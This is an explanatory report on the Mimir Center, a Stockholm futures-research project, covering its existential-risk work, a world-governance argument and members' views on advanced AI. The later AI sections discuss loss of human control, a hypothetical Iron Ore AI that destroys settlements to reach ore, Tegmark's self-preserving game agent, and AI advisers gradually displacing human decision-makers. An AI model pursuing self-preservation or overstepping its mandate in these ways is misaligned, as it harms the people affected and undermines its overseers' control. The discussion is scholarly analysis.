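# The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research: its work on existential risk and AI

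## What the Mimir Center was and what it set out to study

The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research was a research project at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. It ran from 2023 to 2025 with nine researchers, most of them philosophers, and a private grant of 11.2 million Swedish kronor. In *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, the institute described the center's mission as rigorous basic research on the long-term future of civilization.

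The institute began in 1973 as a secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. The government set it up on the advice of a commission under the cabinet minister Alva Myrdal, which had considered what form futures studies should take in Sweden, as the institute recounts in *History of the Institute*. In 1987 it became an independent research foundation with a state subsidy and a government-appointed board, according to the institute's *About us*. Sociologists, philosophers, political scientists and others work there, and all of their research is supposed to take a long-term perspective.

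Much of the center's work concerns how bad a disaster would be and whether anyone could recover from it. An existential risk is a risk of drastically and irreversibly reducing humanity's potential. Extinction would do this, but so would permanent collapse or subjugation. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the human species dying out. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a fifth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe even if civilization recovered within a century. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. People can study these risks without being longtermists, and one of the center's two leaders is a critic of the view.

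### Money and people

The money came through Effective Giving, which advises wealthy donors on where to give. The institute did not name the donor. In its activity report for 2023, *Verksamhetsrapport 2023*, the institute still called the center a "planned" research environment and listed it under the theme "future generations", which is mostly climate research. The theme's largest project, on climate ethics and future generations, had 40.9 million kronor for 2018–2023, and six of the center's nine researchers had worked on it. The institute listed its AI projects under a different theme, on the social effects of new technologies.

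Karim Jebari, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, bioethics and demography, was the center's first leader. Waldemar Ingdahl called him its initiator in *AI-etik, panspermi och okända okändheter* (2024). Joe Roussos, a philosopher who works on decision theory, took over in 2024. In the institute's activity report for that year, *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025), an interview presents Roussos as the year's principal investigator, but the project entry still lists Jebari as leader.

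Among the other members, Gustaf Arrhenius, who is also the institute's director, and H. Orri Stefánsson are professors of practical philosophy. Andrea Asker, Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera have doctorates in philosophy, while Emma Engström has one in environmental modeling and Anders Sandberg has one in computer science. Seven of the nine members are philosophers, so the center was more likely to produce arguments than data.

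### The six questions

The institute listed six areas that the center would explore:

- how to manage space beyond Earth over the long term
- the climate crisis, planetary boundaries and weaknesses that run through whole systems
- stagnation, the collapse of societies and lasting disorder
- how humans relate to other animals
- decisions and strategic planning under great uncertainty
- personal identity and emulated minds

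The list does not include AI. The last item is the closest, since an emulated mind is a particular brain simulated in detail on a computer. By its 2024 report, the institute was describing the center's studies slightly more broadly, including the consequences of new technologies.

It is hard to tell what the center produced. The institute's page about it lists no publications. Several papers by its members bear on the six questions, but the institute presents them as the members' own work, without crediting the center. Arrhenius gave the clearest credit in his foreword to the 2024 report, where he wrote that the center had delivered findings on how a global system of governance could radically reduce humanity's existential risks. The institute's working paper 2025:1 makes this argument for extinction risk, which is narrower than existential risk. The topic also doesn't fit neatly under any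 of the six headings.

### The Hong Kong workshop and other events

The center's best-documented activity is a two-day workshop on ethics, technology and the future, held in Hong Kong on 14 and 15 June 2024. The center supported it together with the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre at Lingnan University and a project on innovation ethics at Kobe University in Japan. Kobe University's *HKCRC–Mimir–P.I.E. Workshop on Ethics, Technology, and the Future* (2024) lists nine talks, four of them by center members Sandberg, Roussos, Mosquera and Jebari. Speakers from outside the center discussed topics including the privacy of smart glasses, the moral agency of AI systems and rule by the knowledgeable. Lingnan University (2024) counted ten talks and described the event as the start of a collaboration between the three groups.

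In the interview for the 2024 report, Roussos said the center wanted contacts beyond the familiar venues in Europe and the United States because research on global catastrophic risk should not suffer from groupthink or come only from people in a narrow cultural and social setting. He was proudest of the resulting network and of several workshops in Stockholm. The network is a real result for a project with a short grant, though it is hard for an outsider to measure.

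Jebari also planned an educational board game to convey research findings to policymakers, and announced a public lecture to introduce the center. The lecture was to cover the center's history, its research on climate change and interlocking crises, and animal suffering.

### Space

The members' most substantial written work is on space, all of it published under their own names. Jebari and Asker published an article, "Saved by the dark forest", in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, and Jebari summarised it for lay readers in the 2024 report. The article concerns a proposal to send radio signals to nearby stars with Earth-like planets, instead of only listening for signals. The danger is that this would reveal our existence to civilizations that might be hostile and better armed.

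The economist Thomas Schelling described a situation with the same structure. A householder with a revolver meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that nobody shoots, but each fears that the other will shoot first and knows that the other has the same fear. Their suspicion grows until both fire. People usually get out of such a trap by talking. Humans and aliens might be unable to, because on a common view in the philosophy of language, the meaning of a phrase lies in how speakers act in relation to it, and humans and aliens communicating across light-years would have no shared practices.

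Jebari and Asker's solution starts from the size of the galaxy, which is about a hundred thousand light-years across. If there is a civilization within a hundred light-years of Earth, it would be an incredible coincidence if there were no others. So there must be a great many civilizations, and some must already have noticed us, yet none has attacked. Distance can't explain this, since by assumption at least one of them is close, so something else must be holding them back. We don't know what it is, but we have good reason to think it applies to our neighbour as well as to us. Both sides can reason this way, so each has less reason to fear an attack and less reason to worry that the other will attack out of fear.

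The inference from our survival looks like the weak step. Only a civilization that hasn't been destroyed can ask why, so we would find ourselves unharmed even in a dangerous galaxy. An attacker alerted by our radio signals also might not have arrived yet, since the signals are only about a century old. The argument is still useful as a point about consistency, because anyone who worries about one hostile neighbour should also suppose that the galaxy is crowded and think through what that implies.

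In the other paper, *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) tried to estimate the ethical value of directed panspermia, in which humans would deliberately spread life between planets. One example, which Sandberg used for a general audience in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, is sending probes with robust microbes to other solar systems. Ethical theories that value life as such favour the attempt, because it would make life more abundant in the cosmos and protect it from extinction risks on Earth. But if the attempt succeeded and sentient creatures evolved, the result could be suffering on an astronomical scale. Sandberg and Soryl argued for a temporary moratorium until people can predict the long-term outcomes, because we are uncertain about both the facts and the ethics, the act may be irreversible, and no global body coordinates how countries develop and use space technology.

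### Climate, collapse and animals

Engström and Jebari's report on food production in 2100 is the most concrete piece on climate and planetary boundaries (estimated limits to how much pressure the Earth's natural systems can bear). Again, the report does not credit the center. They used backcasting, which means choosing a desirable future and working back to what would have to happen first. Their target was to produce 50 percent more food than today with less pressure on land, fresh water and biodiversity, and less water pollution from fertiliser. The three most promising technologies were growing crops in vertical stacks, genetically modifying crops for more efficient photosynthesis, and making convincing substitutes for meat.

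They calculated that these together, if widely adopted, would reduce land use by 54 percent, over-fertilisation by 46 percent and water use by 32 percent. Meat substitutes contributed by far the most. The scheme depends on plentiful, cheap electricity from sources other than fossil fuels, which Jebari called a precondition, not an assumption. Farm subsidies and the status of beef are also obstacles. The figures therefore show what technology could achieve if nearly everything else went right, which is a reasonable use of backcasting, but they give little indication of how likely that outcome is.

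In Hong Kong, Julia Adler, who was not one of the center's nine members, spoke about the effects of climate change on democracy. Ingdahl interviewed Jebari about the same subject, focusing on the Sahel.

No known paper or talk from the center covers stagnation, social collapse or enduring disorder. This gap matters because a collapse without recovery is one of the main ways an existential catastrophe could happen without extinction. The institute did mention "polycrises", meaning several interacting crises, among its subjects of study. Jebari is also writing a book for general readers about how the climate crisis and security policy affect each other and what this means for humanity's future, according to his personal page, *Karim Jebari*. The book would be close to the topic, but he does not present it as the center's.

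Relations between humans and animals received more attention, though mainly in talks. Jebari spoke in Hong Kong about the value of animal welfare. For his lecture on the center, he announced questions about which animals can feel pain, how sentience varies between species and between the life stages of one animal, and what the answers imply for crewed exploration and settlement of space. The link is presumably that settlers would decide which animals to take and how many to breed for food, a major moral decision if insects or fish larvae can suffer.

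Mosquera's talk, "Accidental panspermia: animal population ethics in space", combined the two themes in a different way. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Her title extends the problem to animals that exist beyond Earth by accident.

### Uncertainty and emulated minds

Roussos did the center's known work on great uncertainty. His Hong Kong talk was titled "Unawareness, longtermism and pure time discounting". In decision theory, unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all, which is worse than being unsure how probable it is. Pure time discounting means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. Roussos said in the 2024 interview that the talk drew on an article in progress. He also said that longtermists cannot protect themselves from error by assigning a reasonable probability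 to each outcome, because people are demonstrably bad even at identifying the outcomes that deserve one.

If Roussos is right about the far future, the temporary moratorium proposed by Sandberg and Soryl, who are also in the center's circle, may in practice be permanent. They would lift it once people can predict where seeded life would lead, perhaps over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that may never be possible.

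Of the six headings, the center did the least work on personal identity and emulated minds, with no known publication, talk or event. This was also the only heading with an evident connection to AI, so most of what the center's people have argued about AI comes from other work, much of it done in their own names.

The wider institute did more in that area. Its calendar, *Previous activities*, lists Olle Häggström on large language models and AI risk in May 2023, William MacAskill on planning for a million years in June, and Sandberg on law, AI and Leviathan in September. Theron Pummer spoke on future suffering in May 2024, Anandi Hattiangadi on artificial general intelligence in September 2025, and Natuschka Lee on settling Mars in November 2025. In March 2026 the institute held a conference on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, which at least borders on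 the question of personal identity. The institute lists all of these as its own events and does not mention the center.

### After the grant

In the interview for the 2024 report, Roussos said that a two-year grant had almost run out and that he had spent a good part of his time as leader looking and applying for new funding. There is no sign that he found any for the center itself. Jebari now describes the center in the past tense, as a project that he recently led and that "explored" long-term issues, but he is still developing the board game "within the framework of Mimir".

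The institute has set up a new centre on the consequences of emerging technologies, which it introduces in *PRESCIENT*. Arrhenius leads it with the sociologist Pontus Strimling, and the participants include Engström, Jebari, Roussos, Sandberg and Stefánsson, so six of the Mimir Center's nine people are involved. The institute does not present it as a continuation of the Mimir Center, and its programme is different. The new centre focuses mainly on AI, looks decades ahead, and plans to produce quantitative forecasts, policy scenarios and working software prototypes. From the Mimir Center's list of questions, it keeps decision-making under radical uncertainty, but its programme does not include space, animals or emulated minds.

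## The argument that world governance would bring extinction risk down

One substantial paper carries the center's name, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025). Jebari and Adler argue that if humanity does not die out first, it will probably come under a world system of governance, and that extinction risk will then fall greatly. They define such a system as global institutions that settle disputes between states, promote cooperation and reduce rivalry between great powers, which need not form a single world state.

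Jebari and Adler defend the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is higher now than at any earlier time in human history, and that it will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Few people dispute that the risk is unusually high, though opinions differ about when the dangerous period began. The predicted fall is more controversial. Many writers since the astronomer Carl Sagan have believed in it but seldom argued for it, and Jebari and Adler devote the paper to doing so.

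### Why the predicted fall matters

Whether the risk will fall makes a great difference, and David Thorstad (2023) worked out how much in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and that humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in each one. Cutting only this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f·r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, with a total value of v/r. The benefit is therefore f·r × v/r, which is f·v.

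The risk cancels out because, when r is higher, the same proportional cut removes more risk but the expected future is shorter in the same proportion. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century of human life, which is a lot, but less than the astronomical value many people claim for preventing extinction.

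The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Jebari and Adler calculate that if the risk stayed the same every century, the cumulative risk over 1,000 years would be 84%. They call this extinction risk, although Ord's estimate also covers catastrophes that people would survive, such as permanent collapse. Under either definition, humanity would have only a 16% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years, so it would be unlikely to have a vast future to protect.

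Suppose the risk stays at one in six for three centuries and then falls. Thorstad's formula for N dangerous centuries is f·v·[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r·(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·V, where V is the value of the safe period to anyone who reaches it. The first term is the value the cut adds during the dangerous centuries, and it never exceeds f·v. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by V. With r = 1/6 and N = 3, the total is about 0.42 f·v + 0.116 f·V. V is 99v if the later risk is 1% per century and 9,999v if it is 0.01%.

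| Risk per century after the first three | Value of cutting this century's risk by f | Value of a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (no fall) | f·v | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | about 12 f·v | 1.2 centuries |
| 0.01% | about 1,160 f·v | 116 centuries |

So a modest fall in risk raises the value of prevention about twelvefold, and a very deep one raises it more than a thousandfold. The dangerous period also has to be short. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die this year anyway, and might as well enjoy the time left.

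Thorstad examined three reasons to expect extinction risk to fall and found them all too weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but did not explain how this would cut the risk so far and so fast. Others hope that settling space would protect us, but a misaligned AI or an engineered pandemic could probably reach a colony on Mars. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objected that technology drives the main risks more than consumption does. He added that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. World governance would address this last problem, although Jebari and Adler do not mention Aschenbrenner. Thorstad set aside another possibility, that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilization under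 a single decision-maker.

### How world governance would reduce the risk

Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as one that would significantly reduce the risk of armed conflict between states, have an authority that states accept as legitimate for resolving their conflicts, and make international cooperation much easier. Such a system could be anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly on force.

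The claim that a world system of governance reduces war is true by definition, because a system that did not reduce war would not count as one. The definition leaves open how much extinction risk comes from conflict and poor cooperation, and whether anything that fits it will ever exist.

Jebari and Adler argue that only a very large use of nuclear weapons could cause a nuclear winter (a long collapse in temperatures as soot blocks sunlight) severe enough to threaten extinction, and that only great powers are likely to fight a war on that scale. They think even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their current arsenals, would probably not cause a winter that severe. Great wars can also spread disease, as the First World War did with the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920.

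Great powers create danger even when they do not fight directly, because fear makes them build weapons quickly and carelessly. The Soviet bioweapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler think the American nuclear programme was reckless too, and they expect similar pressure to make AI more dangerous.

Better cooperation would help with almost everything else. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions alone bears the full cost and changes little, but a world authority could tax or sanction countries that don't cut theirs and compensate those that invest. Trust matters because some protective measures are dangerous. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Sagan argued that such a system would increase extinction risk without global institutions. States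 that trusted each other could also spend less on their armed forces, which cost 2.4 trillion dollars worldwide in 2023.

Jebari and Adler sort six risks in a table by cause and remedy. For AI, they give two causes: security competition between great powers leads to an AI arms race, and collective action problems combined with a lack of trust lead to insufficient global regulation. They say a world system of governance would reduce this competition, make collective action problems easier to solve and increase trust.

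The row contains nothing else, and it treats AI risk as a purely political problem. Part of the risk is technical, since developers may not know how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals they intend, and a world authority would not know either. But the authority could let developers slow down without losing to a rival, which may be the most useful thing politics can offer here.

### Why they expect it to happen

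Jebari and Adler draw on three schools in the study of international relations. Realists hold that states put their own security first because no authority stands above them. Early realists rejected the idea of a world state, but some changed their minds because of nuclear weapons. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the new weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that alone controlled them. To avoid such an empire, the political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a federal arrangement in which several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. Even the strongest states would depend on this arrangement for their security.

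But Deudney's argument is about what survival requires, and people often fail to build what they need, so it is poor support for a forecast. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) describes such ideas as marginal in the thinking of nuclear states. He writes that arms control successes began to unravel around the turn of the century and that the prospects of reviving them look dim.

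Constructivists hold that shared ideas, such as honour and recognition, shape how states behave. One of them, Alexander Wendt (2003), argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that states will pass through five stages. They begin as enemies that recognise no rights in each other. They come to accept each other's sovereignty while still fighting limited wars, then give up war, then promise to defend each other, and finally hand a world state the right to use organised violence. They may slip back along the way, but he considers every stage before the last unstable.

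Two forces drive this process. Competition between states makes weapons more destructive, so war becomes harder to bear. People also want others to recognise them as equals, both as individuals and as members of groups, sometimes enough to die for it. Following Hegel, Wendt argues that forced recognition satisfies no one, because a master gains little from the esteem of a slave he considers worthless. Recognition that others can withdraw whenever they like is not enough either, so it is secure only when a world state enforces it as a right. Great powers have the most to lose from such a state, but Wendt expects destructive weapons to spread until the weak can threaten the strong. He suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might also push states towards union.

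Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, still called a world state inevitable, noting that the world had an estimated 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago and has fewer than 200 today. But he now thought the case also needed the moral argument that liberal democracies cannot consistently claim a right to kill foreigners who have no say in the decision. That may be true, but countries can tolerate this inconsistency for a very long time.

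Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to reinforce one another. Trade gives states more to lose from war and creates demand for bodies that settle disputes. Robert Keohane argued that international institutions make treaties easier to negotiate and other states easier to predict. Because institutions are harder to set up than to maintain, states have good reason to keep them. Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy satisfies human needs better than any rival system and will therefore spread and last. Democracies are also less likely to fight each other. Jebari and Adler conclude that these processes could bind states together as closely as the members of the European Union, without creating a world state.

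### Four objections

Thorstad had already considered political unity and thought it would not be enough. Governments look after their own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so a world government would have roughly 20 times as many people to protect as the American government has now, and at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that a world system of governance would change the situation that makes states race and fight, and that their argument does not rely on governments caring more.

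This is a good reply, since two governments can both dread extinction and still be afraid to stop an arms race. But Thorstad's objection was also about the size of the reduction. If the risk fell twentyfold from one in six, it would be about 0.8% per century, and the cut in the example above would be worth about 14 f·v. The risk would have to fall about 1,700-fold to reach 0.01%. Jebari and Adler say the size of the reduction is difficult to predict and offer no estimate.

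The hypothesis also requires extinction risk to fall permanently, or at least for a very long time, and a world system of governance might break up after a few centuries. Jebari and Adler reply that the theorists expect it to last. Wendt thinks that only a world state is stable, Fukuyama thinks that liberal democracy has already beaten its rivals, and Deudney thinks that mutual control of weapons would hold as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. But Wendt allows that outside shocks could destroy a world state, and Deudney's condition could fail once people settle other planets. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

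Jebari and Adler admit that nobody can say with certainty whether the process will take centuries or millennia. They expect centuries because international institutions have grown quickly, from the Helsinki Accords of 1975 to the International Criminal Court in 2002, and because trade rose from about 25% of world GDP in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. Fifty years of data is little evidence for a forecast over centuries, and the same period includes the decline in arms control that Deudney describes. More institutions also do not guarantee more safety. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that the liberal international order has not dealt with the threat of nuclear war.

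In Thorstad's model, cutting risk today is worth less the later the safe period begins, because humanity is less likely to survive until then. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 58% chance of surviving three centuries but only a 16% chance of surviving ten. If the safe period began after ten centuries instead of three, the value of today's cut would drop from about 1,160 f·v to about 320 f·v, even if the later risk were only 0.01% per century.

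The realist John Mearsheimer rejects the whole forecast. He argues that institutions are tools of powerful states, so no state that values its independence will submit to them peacefully. He also thinks conquest cannot unite the world, because armies struggle to cross oceans and hold distant regions, a limit he calls the "stopping power of water". Jebari and Adler reply that technology has weakened the limits that even the British Empire faced. States now have nuclear-powered fleets, equipment in space, long-endurance drones and cyberweapons, and a future hegemon would have even greater reach. On institutions, they note only that liberals disagree with Mearsheimer.

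Jebari and Adler answer the less important half of the objection. If oceans no longer protect states, conquest becomes easier, but a conqueror would still have to overcome other nuclear powers, and Jebari and Adler count great-power war as a significant extinction risk. Assadi describes a way around this, in which AI speeds up one country's growth until it can overwhelm all the others. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump today could take a country from 15% to 95%. Even then, other states would probably not see the resulting authority as legitimate, which Jebari and Adler's definition requires.

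### How far the argument reaches

Jebari and Adler claim that some version of a world system of governance is likely to emerge, without choosing between the three schools. Relying on all three would be sensible if the theories were independent, but their supporters give reasons to think that the rival versions would fail. Anyone who accepted all these criticisms would have to reject every version. Wendt argues that a voluntary liberal peace is unstable because any member could leave and rearm. Deudney opposes the world state that Wendt considers inevitable. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, argues that Deudney's alternative would amount to American dominance, which illiberal nuclear powers would refuse.

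The authors also concede that their argument may not show that civilization could last a billion years, but they think it strengthens the case that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, will be survivable. If the safe period lasted 3,000 years on average, the cut in the example would be worth about 4 f·v. Preventing extinction would then matter several times more than under constant risk, but its value would not be astronomical.

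The paper is also limited by considering only extinction. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, but it does not count against world governance in the paper because humanity would survive. Deudney rejects a world state partly because nobody could escape it if it became tyrannical. Wendt answers that a despotic world state would not last because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition, which assumes they could eventually win. Assadi describes how AI systems that do not age could enforce laws and preserve a set of values indefinitely, which would make a bad world government much harder to remove.

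For AI, the most serious difficulty is time. Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge in 100 to 200 years, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Even if that forecast is wrong by decades, world governance on Wendt's timeline would come too late to manage the arrival of such systems, though it might still help with the dangers that followed.

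More limited coordination could come sooner, and governments began to discuss it in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

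Later that month UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal was close to the global regulation that Jebari and Adler describe as insufficient in their AI row. The talks between the two great powers may build some trust, but so far they have not ended the competition.

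Craig's history of atomic weapons suggests where such efforts could fail. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Stalin would not consider the plan, which required the Soviet Union to accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were no more trusting, and thought that even a 99% guarantee against cheating was not good enough. A binding limit on AI would raise the same problem of inspection, and the public accounts of the Shenzhen talks describe no solution.

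## What the center's researchers hold about advanced AI

The Mimir Center has no known common position on AI. Two of its members, Karim Jebari and Anders Sandberg, have written or spoken about advanced AI at length under their own names. Jebari's two papers on the subject predate the center, while most of Sandberg's work on it has appeared since the center was founded. Jebari doubts that a machine would suddenly slip out of human control. Sandberg treats superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a real prospect, and he worries about what would become of people even if it behaved well. Another member, Emma Engström, studies the nearer-term question of how to predict the spread of AI applications, according to the Institute for Futures Studies.

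### Jebari on the intelligence explosion

Jebari wrote both papers with Joakim Lundborg, who worked at the company Meniga in Stockholm. The papers respond to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI, the machine designs a better one, and the process repeats until the result far surpasses any person or organization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). Such a machine could cause an existential catastrophe if its goals conflicted with ours.

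Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguished intelligence (an individual's cognitive capacity) from "techne" (a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology). Human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, but human techne has improved greatly. An engineer today has much the same brain as a Bronze Age smith, but can help build a jet engine because of schools, machine tools and thousands of colleagues.

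People also differ more in techne than in intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg inferred that if machines overtook humans in techne, the transition would probably take a long time, and that human organizations could control AI. They wanted researchers to work on strategies for controlling it, instead of strategies that assume control is impossible.

The distinction is useful, because even a brilliant machine needs laboratories and factories to change much in the world. The inference from human variation to a slow transition is weaker. A wide range of human ability means that a machine has to improve a lot to cross it, but we can't infer from this how quickly the machine will improve. Each person has to spend decades acquiring techne from scratch, but developers can train a model on much of what humanity has written and then copy it as often as they like.

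### Why AlphaZero cannot become a general agent

DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess and other board games better than any human. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argued that a program like this could not acquire wider goals as it improved.

Jebari and Lundborg call an agent general if it can act in many different kinds of situation. A dog is a general agent, while a thermostat is a very specialized one. They rely on a model of action that goes back to David Hume, in which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, so a better map doesn't give an agent a destination. An agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about. This definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness, and they apply it to machines wherever it helps to predict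 what the machines do.

Jebari and Lundborg argue that "productive" desires, which can direct behavior across a diverse set of situations, make an agent general. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it yields a new desire to eat the salad. They point out that AlphaZero does not even desire to win chess matches, only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it did desire to win matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

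Their argument depends on where desires come from. An agent can correct a belief about whether it is raining by looking out of the window, but it can't acquire a desire for rain in the same way. It has to derive new desires from those it already has or get them from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A derived desire is never more productive than the one it came from. AlphaZero can go from wanting a winning position to wanting to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no amount of skill at chess will lead it to want paperclips. A specialized agent therefore cannot turn itself into a general one through self-improvement alone.

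That rules out what Jebari and Lundborg call spontaneous emergence, a possibility they find in Bostrom's book. It doesn't rule out people building a general agent by mistake, which they illustrate with a machine called Iron Ore AI. The machine is instructed to produce pig iron from iron ore, and because it is not very intelligent, its makers take it for a specialized tool. But the instruction is highly productive. As the machine improves, it learns that there is ore under human settlements, that removing the settlements is the best way to reach it, and that people will resist. Jebari and Lundborg thought that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build one this sophisticated, though they did not try to argue this thoroughly.

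Jebari and Lundborg also answer an example from the physicist Max Tegmark. In a computer game set in a maze, a program earns points when its character saves sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says the program learns to preserve itself. They reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves gives the highest score, and would not avoid a different predator in the same maze. That is plausible for a program trained in one maze with one wolf, but one trained in thousands of mazes with many kinds of predator might well avoid a new one.

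*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, an essay on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, bases its criticism on training. Before training, an AI built to play the strategy game StarCraft has no desires. Afterwards it tries to win, because an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the system's parameters) has changed it. In a complex enough environment, the same process might produce a general agent. Whether the change comes from inside or outside the agent depends on whether we count the optimizer as part of it, which is an arbitrary choice. The essay adds that Bostrom's own example was an evolutionary search, which is a kind of optimizer.

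This objection removes most of the reassurance the argument offers, though it doesn't refute it. Jebari and Lundborg allow for desires that come from outside, and they could count training as an outside influence. But then their result would apply only to a machine that has finished training, while people who fear advanced AI mostly fear what training will produce. A commenter on the essay raised a related problem, that the theory gives no way to tell an Iron Ore AI from an AlphaZero without running it.

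Jebari and Lundborg called their analysis good news because, if general agency has to come from outside the machine, people can monitor and limit the work that would create it. They thought such measures were both feasible and desirable.

In a project led by the political theorist Eva Erman, Jebari is now writing about the future of work, automated decisions in the public sector, and implicit assumptions in the debate on superintelligence. The older papers already question two such assumptions, that intelligence alone is enough to get things done and that a very capable machine will have wide-ranging goals.

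### Sandberg on what would slow a superintelligence down

In *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, the host asked Sandberg to suppose that superintelligence arrived in 2030. Sandberg considered how far the world could change by 2040, but he didn't offer 2030 as his own forecast.

Much of what he described would be slow. A new data center takes a few years to build, and the servers may have to cross the Pacific from Taiwan by ship, which would take just as long if a superintelligence had ordered them. A superintelligence could invent a cargo airship instead, but someone would have to test it and aviation authorities would have to approve it.

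Heat sets a further limit. Sandberg estimated that if humanity used a hundred times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about one degree, however clean the source. That estimate looks low, and a higher one would strengthen Sandberg's point. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, so a hundredfold increase would release about 4 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect, and climate scientists expect that to cause around three degrees of warming in the long run.

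He expects people to put data centers in orbit eventually, but cooling them is hard because there is no air or water to carry heat away. They would have to radiate it, and the amount a surface radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Computer chips work best when they are cold, but a radiator at 20°C gives off only about a third as much heat per square meter as one at 120°C.

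Institutions would also resist. Sandberg noted that the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that measures oxygen in the blood, spread through the world's intensive care units in about ten years because nobody had to work differently. Keyhole surgery took about a generation because surgeons had to relearn their work. He expects managers, doctors and lawyers to defend their positions in the same way. New companies would move faster, since a dismissed engineer could start one with a million virtual employees. He concluded that the world of 2040 might look surprisingly familiar even though it worked quite differently.

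These bottlenecks slow physical change more than they slow the transfer of decisions to machines, and the transfer is what worries him. He said most of the real risk comes from "multipolar" scenarios, in which many AI systems are each useful and fairly well aligned with human wishes. If every company has an AI adviser that gives excellent advice, one good piece of advice will be to dismiss managers who ignore the adviser. Companies that do so will outperform the others, and governments will face similar but weaker pressure. People will remain formally in charge, but the software will make more and more of the decisions.

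### Law, AI and Leviathan

Sandberg has developed this worry into a theory of what law is for. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in fear of one another, so they have good reason to submit to a sovereign who can keep the peace. Bostrom's "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its rule, is a more general version of the idea.

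In *Serf's Up*, presented at a seminar at the institute in September 2023, Sandberg described law as a "natural intelligence singleton". Nobody directs it from the center, but it makes people's behavior regular enough for others to rely on. For example, a stranger will lend money because a court would enforce the debt. Law, like queues and markets, solves coordination problems that are too hard for individuals. Sandberg regards it as a form of thinking that people do collectively, outside their own heads.

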